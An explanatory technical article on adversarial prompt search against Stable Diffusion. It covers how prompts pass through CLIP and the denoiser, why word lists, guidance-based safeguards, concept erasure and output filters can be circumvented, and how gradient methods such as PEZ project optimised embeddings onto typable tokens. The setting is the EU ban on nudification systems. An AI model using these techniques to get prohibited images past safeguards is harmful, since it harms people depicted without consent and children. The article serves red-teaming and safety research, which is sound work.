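# Adversarial prompt search for text-to-image models: optimising continuous embeddings and projecting them onto tokens

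## How a prompt becomes an image, and where safeguards act

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Much of the research on how such models fail uses the Stable Diffusion family because its weights are public, so anyone can download the models and inspect every part.

An adversarial prompt is designed to make a model draw something the wording does not appear to ask for, or something a safeguard should have blocked. People can find some of these prompts by trial and error. A more systematic method works on the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the model uses to process a prompt. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, can adjust those numbers until the model produces a chosen image, and a further step converts them back into words or word fragments that a person could type. In a harmless example from *Revealing Vulnerabilities in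 Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2024), adding two words to the end of an ordinary prompt, or swapping one word for another, made Stable Diffusion draw a rooster and leave out the object the prompt named.

The same technique is a legal problem as well as a technical one when it has other targets. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes public anger over non-consensual nude images from the chatbot Grok. The European Union then amended the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amended Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate imagery of identifiable people without their consent. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the ban has applied since 2 December 2026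 and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The ban can also cover general-purpose image generators. Under the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026), it applies to a system not intended for such material if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Providers must take foreseeable circumvention into account. Typing a strange prompt doesn't modify the system, so the drafters seem to have had this kind of circumvention in mind. However, the Commission's guidelines on the point were still a draft in December 2026, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The recital on child sexual abuse material leaves room for legitimate red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to assess it), but only where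 national law provides a defence.

### From typed text to finished picture

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. It starts from random noise in a compressed space, called the latent space, removes the noise in steps guided by the prompt, and then produces the pixels. The table shows how version 1.5 of the model processes "a man riding a bicycle", a prompt used in *STEDiff* (2026), a paper on making images follow their prompts more closely.

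| Stage | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | The typed text | 77 token numbers |
| Embedding table | The 77 token numbers | 77 token embeddings of 768 numbers each |
| Text encoder | The 77 token embeddings | 77 feature vectors of 768 numbers each |
| Denoiser | A noisy latent, the step number and the text features | A prediction of the noise in that latent |
| Image decoder | The finished latent | A picture in pixels |

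The first three stages belong to CLIP, a pair of text and image encoders that OpenAI released in 2021. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol from the text encoder's fixed vocabulary. The CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), gives a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and a maximum length of 76, but the tokeniser in the released code has 49,408 entries, and the sequence in Stable Diffusion has 77 places. A start marker and an end marker leave 75 places for the user's text. The software discards any tokens beyond that, as *Testing chatbots on the creation of encoders for audio conditioned image generation* (2025) notes in its description of version 1.5. The bicycle prompt has five tokens, so its sequence consists of a start marker, those five tokens and 71 copies of the end marker.

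The model then looks up a stored vector for each token in the embedding table. These vectors don't depend on context at this stage, so "bicycle" gets the same 768 numbers whatever words surround it. The prompt is now a matrix of 77 rows and 768 columns, or 59,136 numbers.

The embedding table converts discrete tokens into continuous vectors. Its 49,408 token embeddings are isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, but the text encoder accepts any vector of the right length because it only does arithmetic on the numbers it receives. A hard prompt consists of vocabulary tokens and enters as text at the tokeniser. A soft prompt is a sequence of freely adjustable vectors that need not match any token, and it enters after the embedding table. Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prompting4Debugging* that soft prompts offer a larger space to search, but people usually cannot interpret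 them and they often fail on other models. The text box of an image service also accepts only text, so anyone who wants to type in an optimised soft prompt has to replace each vector with a nearby token embedding, a step known as projection.

The text encoder is a transformer, a network that mixes information between positions in a sequence. In CLIP, the feature at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the feature for "man" contains no information about the bicycle. The end marker comes after all the words, so its feature can include information from the whole sentence. *STEDiff* reports that a single end-marker feature was enough to generate images similar to those from the full set of end markers.

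The denoiser does most of the work. Its design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which trained an autoencoder first: an encoder that shrinks an image into a latent and a decoder that restores it. With a downsampling factor of 8, which the paper used for its text-to-image model, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, or 4,096 places to process where there had been 262,144. To train the denoiser, the researchers took the latent of a captioned image, added a known amount of random noise, and adjusted the weights to reduce the error in predicting that noise:

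$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t,\, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise that the researchers added, $z_t$ the noisy latent at step $t$, $c$ the text features, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the denoiser's prediction. The expectation averages over images, steps and noise samples. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts part of the noise that the denoiser predicts.

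Text enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers. Each position in the latent yields a query vector, and each of the 77 text features yields a key and a value. For each query, the layer scores how well it matches each key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and passes on the weighted average of the values. A region that is becoming a wheel can therefore draw heavily on the feature for "bicycle" and hardly at all on the one for "man".

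At every step Stable Diffusion makes a second prediction, for an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing) + s\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing)\right]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ denotes the empty prompt and $s$ the guidance scale. Suppose that at one place in the latent the denoiser predicts 0.20 for the empty prompt and 0.30 for the bicycle prompt. With a scale of 10, which the latent diffusion paper used for some of its sample pictures, the guided value is 0.20 + 10 × 0.10 = 1.20. The prompt's contribution is ten times as large as it would be without guidance. Several safeguards work by changing this calculation.

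When the last step is over, the image decoder converts the latent into pixels in a single pass. The text plays no further part.

The original latent diffusion paper trained its own text encoder together with the denoiser instead of using CLIP, and took the tokeniser from another language model, BERT. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that developers can either train the encoder along with the denoiser or use a finished one and leave it frozen. Stable Diffusion's developers used a frozen CLIP encoder. *Generative Models* (2026) calls CLIP the dominant text encoder for image generation and says DALL-E and Flux also use it. An outsider may therefore have an exact copy of a model's text encoder without having seen the rest of the model.

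### CLIP and cosine similarity

CLIP measures how well a text and an image match, and many prompt searches optimise that measure. Its text and image encoders were trained jointly on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Within each batch, training raised the similarity between each image and its own text and lowered it for the roughly 1.07 billion mismatched pairs. Both encoders output vectors of the same length, so a sentence and a photograph become points in the same space.

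The similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths.

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

If a text vector is (1, 2, 2) and an image vector is (2, 2, 1), the products of their matching entries are 2, 4 and 2, which sum to 8. Each vector has length 3, the square root of 1 + 4 + 4, so the cosine similarity is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. For a different image with the vector (2, −2, 1), the products are 2, −4 and 2, so the sum and the similarity are both 0. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so an image vector of (20, 20, 10) would also score 0.89 against the text. CLIP first scales all its vectors to length 1, so the sum of products equals the cosine similarity.

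The formula is smooth, which makes it useful for prompt search. A small change in any entry of the text vector changes the score by a small, calculable amount, so a search procedure can choose changes that raise the score and move the text vector towards that of a reference image, such as a photograph of a rooster.

*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains how the vector in this calculation differs from what Stable Diffusion uses. To compare a text with an image, CLIP takes the feature at the end marker and multiplies it by one more matrix, the textual projection layer (unrelated to the projection of soft prompts onto tokens). Stable Diffusion skips that matrix and gives the denoiser the features at all 77 positions. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) stresses that CLIP's training directly optimised only the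 end-marker feature and shaped the others as a side effect, and warns that the denoiser may therefore attend to features that were not trained to carry meaning. So a prompt can score well on similarity to a rooster and still fail to produce one. The *STEDiff* result on single end markers suggests that the gap between similarity and output is often small, because so much of the sentence's content collects at the end marker, but anyone who searches by similarity still has to check the generated images.

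### Safeguards along the path

Developers have put safeguards at nearly every point on this path, and their weaknesses follow largely from what information reaches them.

Before generation, a safeguard can check only the prompt. The simplest check is a word list, which Zhang, Wang and Liu model as a function that returns 1 if a prompt contains any word related to the unwanted category and 0 otherwise. This filter takes little compute and works when a user asks plainly for forbidden content. But it doesn't assess what the denoiser would draw, so it passes any prompt whose words have no visible connection to the target. A prompt classifier, a trained model that scores the text as a whole, can catch paraphrases that a list would miss, but it must still predict the image from the words. Neither check applies to a soft prompt, which never exists as text.

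Some safeguards steer the image away from unwanted content during generation. Chin and colleagues call these methods guidance-based and include negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2023. A negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula. If the denoiser in the numerical example above predicts 0.28 for a description of the unwanted content, the guided value falls from 1.20 to 0.28 + 10 × (0.30 − 0.28) = 0.48. Guidance now amplifies much less of what the user's prompt shares with the unwanted description, while still amplifying the differences between them. Safe Latent Diffusion applies the same idea using a text, fixed by the developer, that names the unwanted concepts. The denoiser makes an additional prediction for this text, and the method corrects each step away from that prediction.

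Guidance uses more information than a word list does, because it operates on the denoiser's predictions for the image in progress. But the model's weights can still produce the unwanted content, and anyone running the model on their own machine can remove the protection by deleting some extra arithmetic.

Concept erasure changes the model's weights. Erased Stable Diffusion, by Gandikota and colleagues (2023), is the example that most later work tests. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original denoiser and fine-tunes a second one (continues its training on a narrow task). When given the concept's name, the second denoiser is trained to predict the original model's output pushed away from that concept. This is much the same correction that a negative prompt makes at every step, except that training builds it permanently into the network, leaving no separate safeguard to switch off.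 Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, sort erasure targets into harmful concepts, painting styles such as Van Gogh's, and classes of object.

Erasure changes how the denoiser responds to certain text features, chiefly those that the concept's name produces, and doesn't inspect anything when the model is in use. Erased Stable Diffusion leaves the tokeniser, embedding table and text encoder unchanged. Experiments are needed to tell whether erasure has removed the model's knowledge of the concept or only the usual way of reaching it. Zhang, Jia and colleagues call current erasure methods heuristic and approximate, and their results, like those of Chin and colleagues, show that optimised prompts can often bring an erased concept back.

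Developers can also filter most of the unwanted content out of the training data and train a new model on the rest. This is expensive and imperfect. Zhang, Jia and colleagues cite Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data but could still generate some harmful content.

After generation, an image classifier can examine the finished picture and block it. Because the classifier checks the picture itself, it can detect unwanted content however odd the prompt was. It can still make mistakes, and it doesn't change the underlying model. Zhang, Jia and colleagues observe that users can readily disable such filters. That is true of a downloaded model, where a filter can be nearly worthless. It can be quite valuable on a hosted service, because it runs on the provider's computers, where users can't disable it.

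The recital in the EU regulation lists possible safeguards in a similar order, from data cleaning and refusal training through prompt guardrails to content classification and filtering, but does not rank them. The measures used must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood.

### Access, and what a gradient search needs

How an attacker can search for an adversarial prompt depends on which parts of the model they can access. With white-box access, they have all the weights and can compute gradients through any component. With black-box access, they can only submit prompts and see the resulting images. Zhang, Wang and Liu use an intermediate setting they call grey-box, in which the attacker can access the text encoder but not the denoiser or the image decoder.

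A gradient gives, for each number in a soft prompt, the rate at which the loss (the quantity the search tries to reduce) would change if that number moved slightly. Computing it means working backwards from the loss to the prompt through every layer in between, which requires those layers' weights. The access a search needs therefore depends on where it measures its loss. If the loss compares the text encoder's output with the CLIP vector of a reference image, the calculation doesn't involve the denoiser, so grey-box access is enough. Zhang, Wang and Liu consider grey-box access a realistic assumption because so many diffusion models use a frozen, public CLIP encoder. If the loss compares noise predictions, as in the work of Chin and colleagues and of Zhang, Jia and colleagues, the gradient must also pass back through the denoiser, so the search needs white-box access.

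An attacker with black-box access has no gradients, so they must either try many prompts and learn from the resulting images, or find a prompt on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. An earlier black-box search took the first approach, and Chin and colleagues describe it as requiring a lot of computation because it could not use the intermediate denoising steps.

Developers testing their own models have white-box access, and so does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. A hosted service gives its users only black-box access, but if the provider built it on an open model, outsiders can download that closely related model and run the gradient search on it.

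## Turning an optimised embedding back into tokens

Projection turns an optimised soft prompt into text that someone can type. Deciding when to apply it is difficult, because the loss at a token's embedding can differ greatly from the loss at a nearby vector.

A vocabulary of 49,408 tokens allows about 3.6 × 10³⁷ hard prompts of eight tokens, which is too many to try. Gradient descent avoids trying them all, but it works on soft prompts, which are continuous vectors. A search can project these vectors onto tokens once at the end, project them after every step, or keep them continuous throughout and use their projection only to compute the gradient.

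In the formulas below, $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size (learning rate), and $P$ is the soft prompt, which has one row per token position. Replacing each row of $P$ with the nearest token embedding gives the hard prompt, $\mathrm{Proj}(P)$. The optimisation changes only $P$, not the model's weights.

### Projecting once, at the end

The most direct method runs ordinary gradient descent for $T$ steps and then rounds the result to tokens:

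$$P_{i+1} = P_i - \eta\,\nabla L(P_i), \qquad \text{result} = \mathrm{Proj}(P_T)$$

This search never computes the loss at a token, so nothing steers it towards embeddings whose nearby tokens have a low loss. Suppose that an embedding were one number instead of 768 and that the vocabulary had two tokens, at 0 and 1. The token at 0 has a loss of 5, the token at 1 has a loss of 1, and the loss is lowest at 0.4, where there is no token. Gradient descent finds 0.4, which is closer to 0 than to 1, so projection picks the token at 0 even though the other token has a lower loss.

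The loss rises steeply on one side of 0.4 and gently on the other, but the distance to a token doesn't reflect this difference. In a deep network, the loss isn't guaranteed to rise equally fast in all directions, so the nearest token may not be the best one.

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, measured how loose the link between a soft prompt and its projection can become. They worked with a language model, GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. They placed a soft prompt in front of each input and optimised it until the frozen model could sort texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. They also chose 62 target texts unrelated to these tasks: 32 instructions written for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large corpus. For each target text, they looked for a soft prompt that did the classification task well and still projected onto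 that text, by minimising

$$L(P) + \frac{\gamma}{M}\,\lVert P - E_{\text{text}}\rVert^2$$

Here $E_{\text{text}}$ contains the token embeddings of the target text, $M$ is the text's length in tokens, and $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets the strength of the pull towards the text. Each search started at the target text's own embeddings and ran for 2,000 steps. The researchers repeated each search with three random seeds and also trained a second set of soft prompts of the same lengths without the pull.

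| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Overlap of projection with target text (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Question types | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

An overlap of 94% or more generally means that one word differs. In one case, a soft prompt for grading film reviews projected exactly onto a line of program code and still reached 50.5% accuracy, about the average for unconstrained prompts. Soft prompts that projected onto a correct description of their task did no better than those that projected onto irrelevant text. Both groups lost roughly 1.5% of their accuracy relative to the unconstrained prompts. The loss was smaller in larger models. On two-grade film reviews, it was 1.2%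 for a model with 124 million weights and 0.2% for one with 1.5 billion. Prompts of only four tokens were an exception, with an overlap that stayed below 60%.

Any vector within half the distance from a token to its closest neighbour projects onto that token, so infinitely many soft prompts project onto each hard prompt. According to Khashabi and colleagues, these soft prompts can produce very different outputs because they enter before the first layer, and the many layers that follow can amplify small differences between them.

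*Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) and *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) both cite this study as evidence that projecting a good soft prompt sharply lowers its performance. That is an inference, because the study's accuracies are for the soft prompts, not for the texts they project onto. The inference is hard to doubt when the text is a line of code. But the researchers in the study deliberately pulled the soft prompts towards irrelevant text, which an ordinary search does not do, so the result is closer to the worst case than to the typical one.

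### Projecting after every step

A search can avoid a bad surprise at the end by returning to the tokens after each update:

$$P_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left[P_i - \eta\,\nabla L(P_i)\right]$$

Shi and colleagues call this AutoPrompt-SGD, after AutoPrompt, an earlier method that uses the same gradient to suggest token swaps. (SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent.) From the first projection on, the search computes every loss on a prompt that someone could type. But projection discards any movement too small to reach another token.

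A two-dimensional example shows the drawback. The vocabulary has three tokens, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, 0), and the loss is half the squared distance to the point (0.2, 0.9). The loss is 0.725 at A, 0.025 at B and 1.125 at C, so B is by far the best token. The gradient at any point is that point minus (0.2, 0.9). The search starts at (0.9, 0.1) with a step size of 0.3.

The first step leads to (0.69, 0.34), which projects to A. At A the gradient is (0.8, −0.9), so the next step leads to (0.76, 0.27). This step goes in the right direction, but A is still the nearest token, so projection returns the search to (1, 0). Every later step starts from the same point with the same gradient, so the search never leaves A, where the loss is 29 times that at B.

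A larger step would have solved the problem. With a step size of 0.6, the search moves from A to (0.52, 0.54), which is slightly nearer to B, and then stays at B. With a step size of 4, it jumps back and forth between A and B. The method therefore works only within a range of step sizes. That range depends on how far apart the tokens are and how steep the loss is, and nobody knows it beforehand. Shi and colleagues tried step sizes from 0.3 to 10, whereas Khashabi and colleagues had used 0.01 for their soft prompts. When Wen and colleagues varied the step size from 0.001 to 100, the methods that project at every step did hardly better than a random prompt at the smallest step sizes.

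FluentPrompt, the main method of Shi and colleagues, adds random noise before each projection:

$$P_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\left[P_i - \eta\,\nabla L(P_i) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta_i}\;z\right]$$

Here $z$ is a set of random numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and $\beta_i$ shrinks from 1 to 0.0001 during the run. Gradient descent with this noise is called Langevin dynamics. In the two-dimensional example, the noise initially has a standard deviation of 0.77 in each coordinate, so a step from A has about a one in three chance of ending nearer to B than to A. By the end, the standard deviation is below 0.01, which is too small for the search to escape.

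FluentPrompt also adds a fluency term to the loss, which penalises prompts with low probability under the language model. In the best runs, this term has a weight of 0.003 and the task loss has a weight of 0.997.

These methods can work well with a suitable step size. When GPT-2 Large classified film reviews as positive or negative, five tokens from AutoPrompt-SGD raised accuracy from 66.5% to 87.6%, and FluentPrompt reached 87.5% with prompts that were much easier to read. The noise made the prompts more varied but not more accurate, with average accuracy on the same task at 85.5% with noise and 86.5% without it. The fluency term raised accuracy on all three datasets Shi and colleagues used, with the largest gain on Amazon product reviews, from 75.3% to 86.4%.

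### Keeping the continuous vectors: PEZ

Wen and colleagues took their solution from research on neural networks with binary weights, which can only be −1 or +1. Training such a network raises the same difficulty as searching for a hard prompt. If a weight is +1 and each training step lowers it by 0.05, rounding after every step turns 0.95 back into 1, so the weight never changes.

The remedy is to store a continuous copy of the weight. The network computes with the rounded value, but training updates the copy. If the copy starts at 0.3, it falls to −0.05 after seven steps, and the rounded weight flips from +1 to −1. Wen and colleagues trace this idea to Courbariaux and colleagues in 2015. They report that optimisers of this type gave consistently higher accuracy than the older approach of rounding after each step, which lacks the convergence guarantees of continuous optimisation. They call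 the older approach stochastic rounding, but strictly that term means rounding at random, with the nearer value more likely, so a weight would flip occasionally even without a continuous copy.

Their algorithm, PEZ, does the same with prompts. It computes the gradient at the projected hard prompt but applies it to the soft prompt:

$$P'_i = \mathrm{Proj}(P_i), \qquad P_{i+1} = P_i - \eta\,\nabla L(P'_i)$$

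The whole procedure is short:

1. Draw random token embeddings from the vocabulary, one for each position. These form the initial soft prompt.
2. Project the soft prompt to get a hard prompt.
3. Run the hard prompt through the frozen model, and compute the loss and its gradient with respect to the hard prompt's embeddings.
4. Subtract that gradient, multiplied by the step size, from the soft prompt.
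5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then project the soft prompt a last time.

Zhang, Wang and Liu, whose rooster example appeared earlier, use the same update with Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

Here is what happens to the two-dimensional example under both methods, from the same start and with the same step size of 0.3.

| Step | Projecting every step | PEZ: soft vector | PEZ: nearest token | PEZ: loss at that token |
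|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.90, 0.10) | A | 0.725 |
| 1 | A | (0.66, 0.37) | A | 0.725 |
| 2 | A | (0.42, 0.64) | B | 0.025 |
| 3 | A | (0.48, 0.61) | B | 0.025 |
| 4 | A | (0.54, 0.58) | B | 0.025 |
| 5 | A | (0.60, 0.55) | A | 0.725 |

The other method computes the gradient at A again and again. PEZ does so only twice, because its moves add up and the second one carries the soft vector across the line halfway between A and B. With a step size of 0.01, PEZ would still cross that line, but it would need 48 steps. This fits the step-size experiment of Wen and colleagues, in which PEZ performed reliably at step sizes from 0.001 to 100.

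At step 5 the search is back at A. B is the best token, but the loss is lowest elsewhere, so the gradient at B is (−0.2, 0.1) rather than zero. Each step at B moves the soft vector by (0.06, −0.03), and three of these steps are enough to return it to A's side of the line. One step at A then sends it back to B. The cycle repeats indefinitely, with about 85% of the steps at B and 15% at A.

The published algorithm returns the projection of the last soft prompt, so stopping this run at an unlucky moment would give the worse token. In practice, PEZ records the best hard prompt it has visited and returns that instead. This adds almost no computation, since each step already runs the model on a hard prompt.

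PEZ also solves the one-dimensional problem. If the loss follows one parabola to the left of 0.4 and another to the right, its slope is −25 at token 0 and about 3.3 at token 1. A soft vector at 0.4 projects to token 0, so PEZ uses the slope of −25. With a step size of 0.01, one step moves the vector to 0.65, which projects to token 1. A search that projects only at the end stops at 0.4, where the slope is zero, without using the slope at token 0.

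PEZ is modestly more accurate than projecting every step when all the methods have a suitable step size. Wen and colleagues compared the methods on text classification with GPT-2 Large, using ten-token prompts and reporting the best of three step sizes for each. The PEZ figures below are for the version without a fluency term.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
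| AutoPrompt-SGD | 87.6% | 74.4% | 87.8% |
| FluentPrompt | 88.3% | 74.6% | 87.4% |
| PEZ | 88.1% | 77.1% | 87.7% |
| Soft prompt, never projected | 93.4% | 92.8% | 94.7% |

In the table, PEZ leads only on news topics, though it also scored slightly higher than both alternatives at recovering prompts from images. Its main practical advantage is that it needs less tuning. Restricting the prompt to real tokens lowered scores by 5 to 16 percentage points (last row), a much larger effect than the choice among the three projection methods.

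### Why the gradient is only an approximation

PEZ is designed to lower $L(\mathrm{Proj}(P))$, the loss of the hard prompt. This loss stays constant as the soft prompt $P$ changes, unless the projection switches to a different token. For example, moving the soft vector from (0.66, 0.37) to (0.65, 0.38) changes nothing, because both points project to A. The true gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would never move the soft prompt. On the boundary between two tokens, where the loss jumps, the gradient doesn't exist.

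PEZ gets around this by taking the gradient with respect to the token embedding and using it unchanged for the soft vector, as if projection had no effect on the gradient. This substitution, known as a straight-through estimator, usually gives a sensible direction but is not guaranteed to.

A second source of error is that a gradient describes the loss only near the current token, and other tokens may be far away. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient at A predicts that switching to B would lower the loss by 1.7, but the switch lowers it by only 0.7. It also predicts that switching to C would lower the loss by 1.6, but that switch raises it by 0.4. The prediction ignores the curvature of the loss, so the error grows with the square of the distance.

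The soft vector can also drift. The gradient in PEZ depends only on which token is nearest, so nothing pulls a vector back once it has moved far from the tokens. In the example, the sum of the vector's two coordinates grows by 0.03 at every step, whether A or B is nearest. It starts at 1, the same sum as for A and for B, and reaches 4 after 100 steps. The drift does no harm here because it runs parallel to the boundary between the region nearest A and the region nearest B. With a larger vocabulary, a very long vector can become slow to change direction. For their image experiments, Wen and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales the steps and can also shrink the vectors slightly at each step.

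The gradient for each position in a prompt estimates the effect of replacing that token while all the others stay the same, but several tokens may change in one step. Two replacements that would each help alone can be worse together, particularly when the text encoder's layers mix information between positions.

For all these reasons, the loss does not fall steadily, and different starting points lead to different prompts. Wen and colleagues found that running PEZ from five random starts and keeping the prompt with the lowest loss worked better than a single run. It is therefore risky to conclude much from a single failed search, whether the goal is to find an adversarial prompt or to show that a model is safe.

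### What counts as the nearest token

Researchers use several definitions of "nearest". Shi and colleagues choose the token with the smallest straight-line distance. Khashabi and colleagues choose the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with the soft vector (the sum of the products of their matching entries). In practice, PEZ scales all the vectors to length 1 first, so it chooses the token with the highest cosine similarity.

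In the example with A, B and C, all three rules agree because every token embedding has length 1. They can disagree when the lengths differ, as with a soft vector at (1, 1) and three new tokens, D = (1, 0.6), E = (3, 0) and F = (0.3, 0.3).

| Token | Straight-line distance | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = (1, 0.6) | **0.40** | 1.6 | 0.97 |
| E = (3, 0) | 2.24 | **3.0** | 0.71 |
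| F = (0.3, 0.3) | 0.99 | 0.6 | **1.00** |

Each rule gives a different token. The dot product favours long embeddings, even when they point in a rather different direction. Cosine similarity ignores length, so F is the nearest token by that measure although it is much shorter than the soft vector. Drift in length also matters less with cosine similarity, because a vector that only grows longer keeps the same nearest token. Straight-line distance depends on both length and direction.

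Khashabi and colleagues' proof that infinitely many vectors project onto every token applies only when projection uses a true distance, which a dot product is not. With a dot product, a token whose embedding lies in the middle of the others can never have the highest score, so projection would never select it. They argue separately that almost all conceivable projection rules are infinite-to-one, and their experiments with the dot product are consistent with this.

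A search can project each embedding onto the nearest token in a chosen list, rather than in the whole vocabulary, and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. Wen and colleagues tried this with a bank of artist names and phrases from prompt writing, which improved PEZ's image scores on all four of their datasets. Zhang, Wang and Liu removed non-English tokens to make the results easier to read, and also removed words related to the target.

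A list of forbidden words is a limited safeguard because it excludes certain tokens from the search without changing the loss at the ones that remain. It hinders the search less when good substitutes are available. In the two-dimensional example, forbidding B raises the lowest possible loss from 0.025 to 0.725, because neither A nor C is close to the optimum. A vocabulary of 49,408 tokens provides many more alternatives, and combinations of tokens provide more still.

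Restricting a prompt search to familiar words doesn't necessarily improve its results. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) describes a search for prompts that make a language model behave as it does with a given original prompt. Limiting the vocabulary to common English tokens didn't bring the model's behaviour any closer to the original, and a fluency penalty made the match worse. Shi and colleagues found that their fluency term improved accuracy, but they were optimising for a classification task, where many different prompts can work, and fewer readable prompts can reproduce the effect of one particular prompt.

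Optimised prompts are still generally hard to read. *EDITOR* (2025), a paper on recovering prompts from images, finds that existing methods fall short on either interpretability or image similarity. Captioning models write fluent descriptions that often fail to reproduce the image. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that PEZ's prompts contain informative words but may also include several tokens that nobody can interpret.

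### Inverting the text encoder's output

All the methods so far optimise the text encoder's input vectors, each of which can be matched to an entry in the embedding table. Another approach is to optimise the encoder's output and then look for a text that would produce it. No lookup table can map this output back to text, because the encoder has already mixed information from the whole prompt. The search therefore needs a second model trained to turn an output vector back into text.

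Du, Liu and Zhou (2025) use this approach for one class of systems in *Misalignment Attack on Text-to-Image Models via Text Embedding Optimization and Inversion*. Their inversion model follows an existing design called Vec2Text, in which one network makes a first guess at the text from the vector and a second network corrects it. Training both took about two weeks on one high-end graphics processor. The trained model works on new vectors without further training, but only if they come from the text encoder it was trained on.

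The main difficulty is that most vectors don't correspond to any text. Vectors for real sentences occupy a small part of the space, and an unconstrained search soon leaves it. Du and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that keeps a simple statistic of the vector close to its average for real text. The recovered text still doesn't reproduce the optimised vector exactly and sometimes fails to generate the intended picture, so they check the picture and repeat the search a limited number of times.

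Du and colleagues apply inversion only to an image-editing system built on a generative adversarial network, an older type of generator. This system receives the whole text as a single vector. Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives 77 feature vectors, which they consider hard to turn back into tokens directly. For diffusion models, they return to optimising token embeddings and projecting them onto the vocabulary during the search.

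They justify this by observing that replacing token embeddings with their nearest neighbours barely changed the text features or the final image. That seems at odds with the findings of Khashabi and colleagues, whose soft prompts lay close to the embeddings of a text but performed an unrelated task. The two results come from different models and searches, and the earlier study explicitly favoured soft prompts whose behaviour differed from the text they projected onto. Closeness to a token evidently doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, so a search still has to run the projected prompt through the model to find out what it does.

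## Using similarity to a reference image as the objective

PEZ works with any loss that has a gradient. For pictures, the cheapest common choice needs only CLIP and an image of the target. The search scores a prompt by the cosine similarity between its text vector and the reference image's vector, and tries to raise that score. Wen and colleagues used this loss in their image experiments:

$$L(P', x) = 1 - \cos\left(f(P'),\, g(x)\right)$$

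Here $P'$ is the projected hard prompt, $x$ the reference image, $f$ CLIP's text encoder and $g$ its image encoder. The loss is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

A single photograph of a rooster also shows a particular farmyard in a particular light. Zhang, Wang and Liu therefore average the loss over several reference images:

$$L(P') = \frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\left[1 - \cos\left(f(P'),\, g(x_u)\right)\right]$$

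Suppose CLIP vectors had only two entries, one for the rooster and one for the background, and two photographs had the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). A prompt with the vector (0.8, 0.6) matches the first photograph perfectly, but its similarity to the second is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so its average loss is 0.36. A prompt with the vector (1, 0) describes only the rooster and has a similarity of 0.8 to each photograph, so its average loss is lower, at 0.20.

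Real CLIP vectors don't have such neatly labelled entries, but the averaging works the same way. All the vectors have length 1, so the average similarity equals the dot product of the text vector with the mean of the reference vectors. A search can compute that mean once at the start, so each step takes no more computation with ten references than with one.

### What the search saves by skipping the denoiser

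The image encoder processes the reference images once, and each optimisation step then takes one forward and one backward pass through the text encoder. The loss doesn't depend on a latent, a noise prediction or a finished picture, so computing it doesn't require running the denoiser. Generating one picture with 25 denoising steps and guidance takes 50 denoiser predictions, and a gradient through the whole process would have to pass back through all of them.

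In *On the Multi-modal Vulnerability of Diffusion Models*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran 10,000 steps of a CLIP-based search in about six minutes on one Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Each step took roughly 0.04 seconds, whereas a diffusion model may take several seconds to produce one image.

The saving is larger still for methods that test many candidate prompts at each step. Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, estimate that one such method would have to generate at least 512 images per step if it judged candidates by the images they produce. Over the 3,000 steps they allow, that is about 1.5 million images for one prompt, which would take more than a month at two seconds per image.

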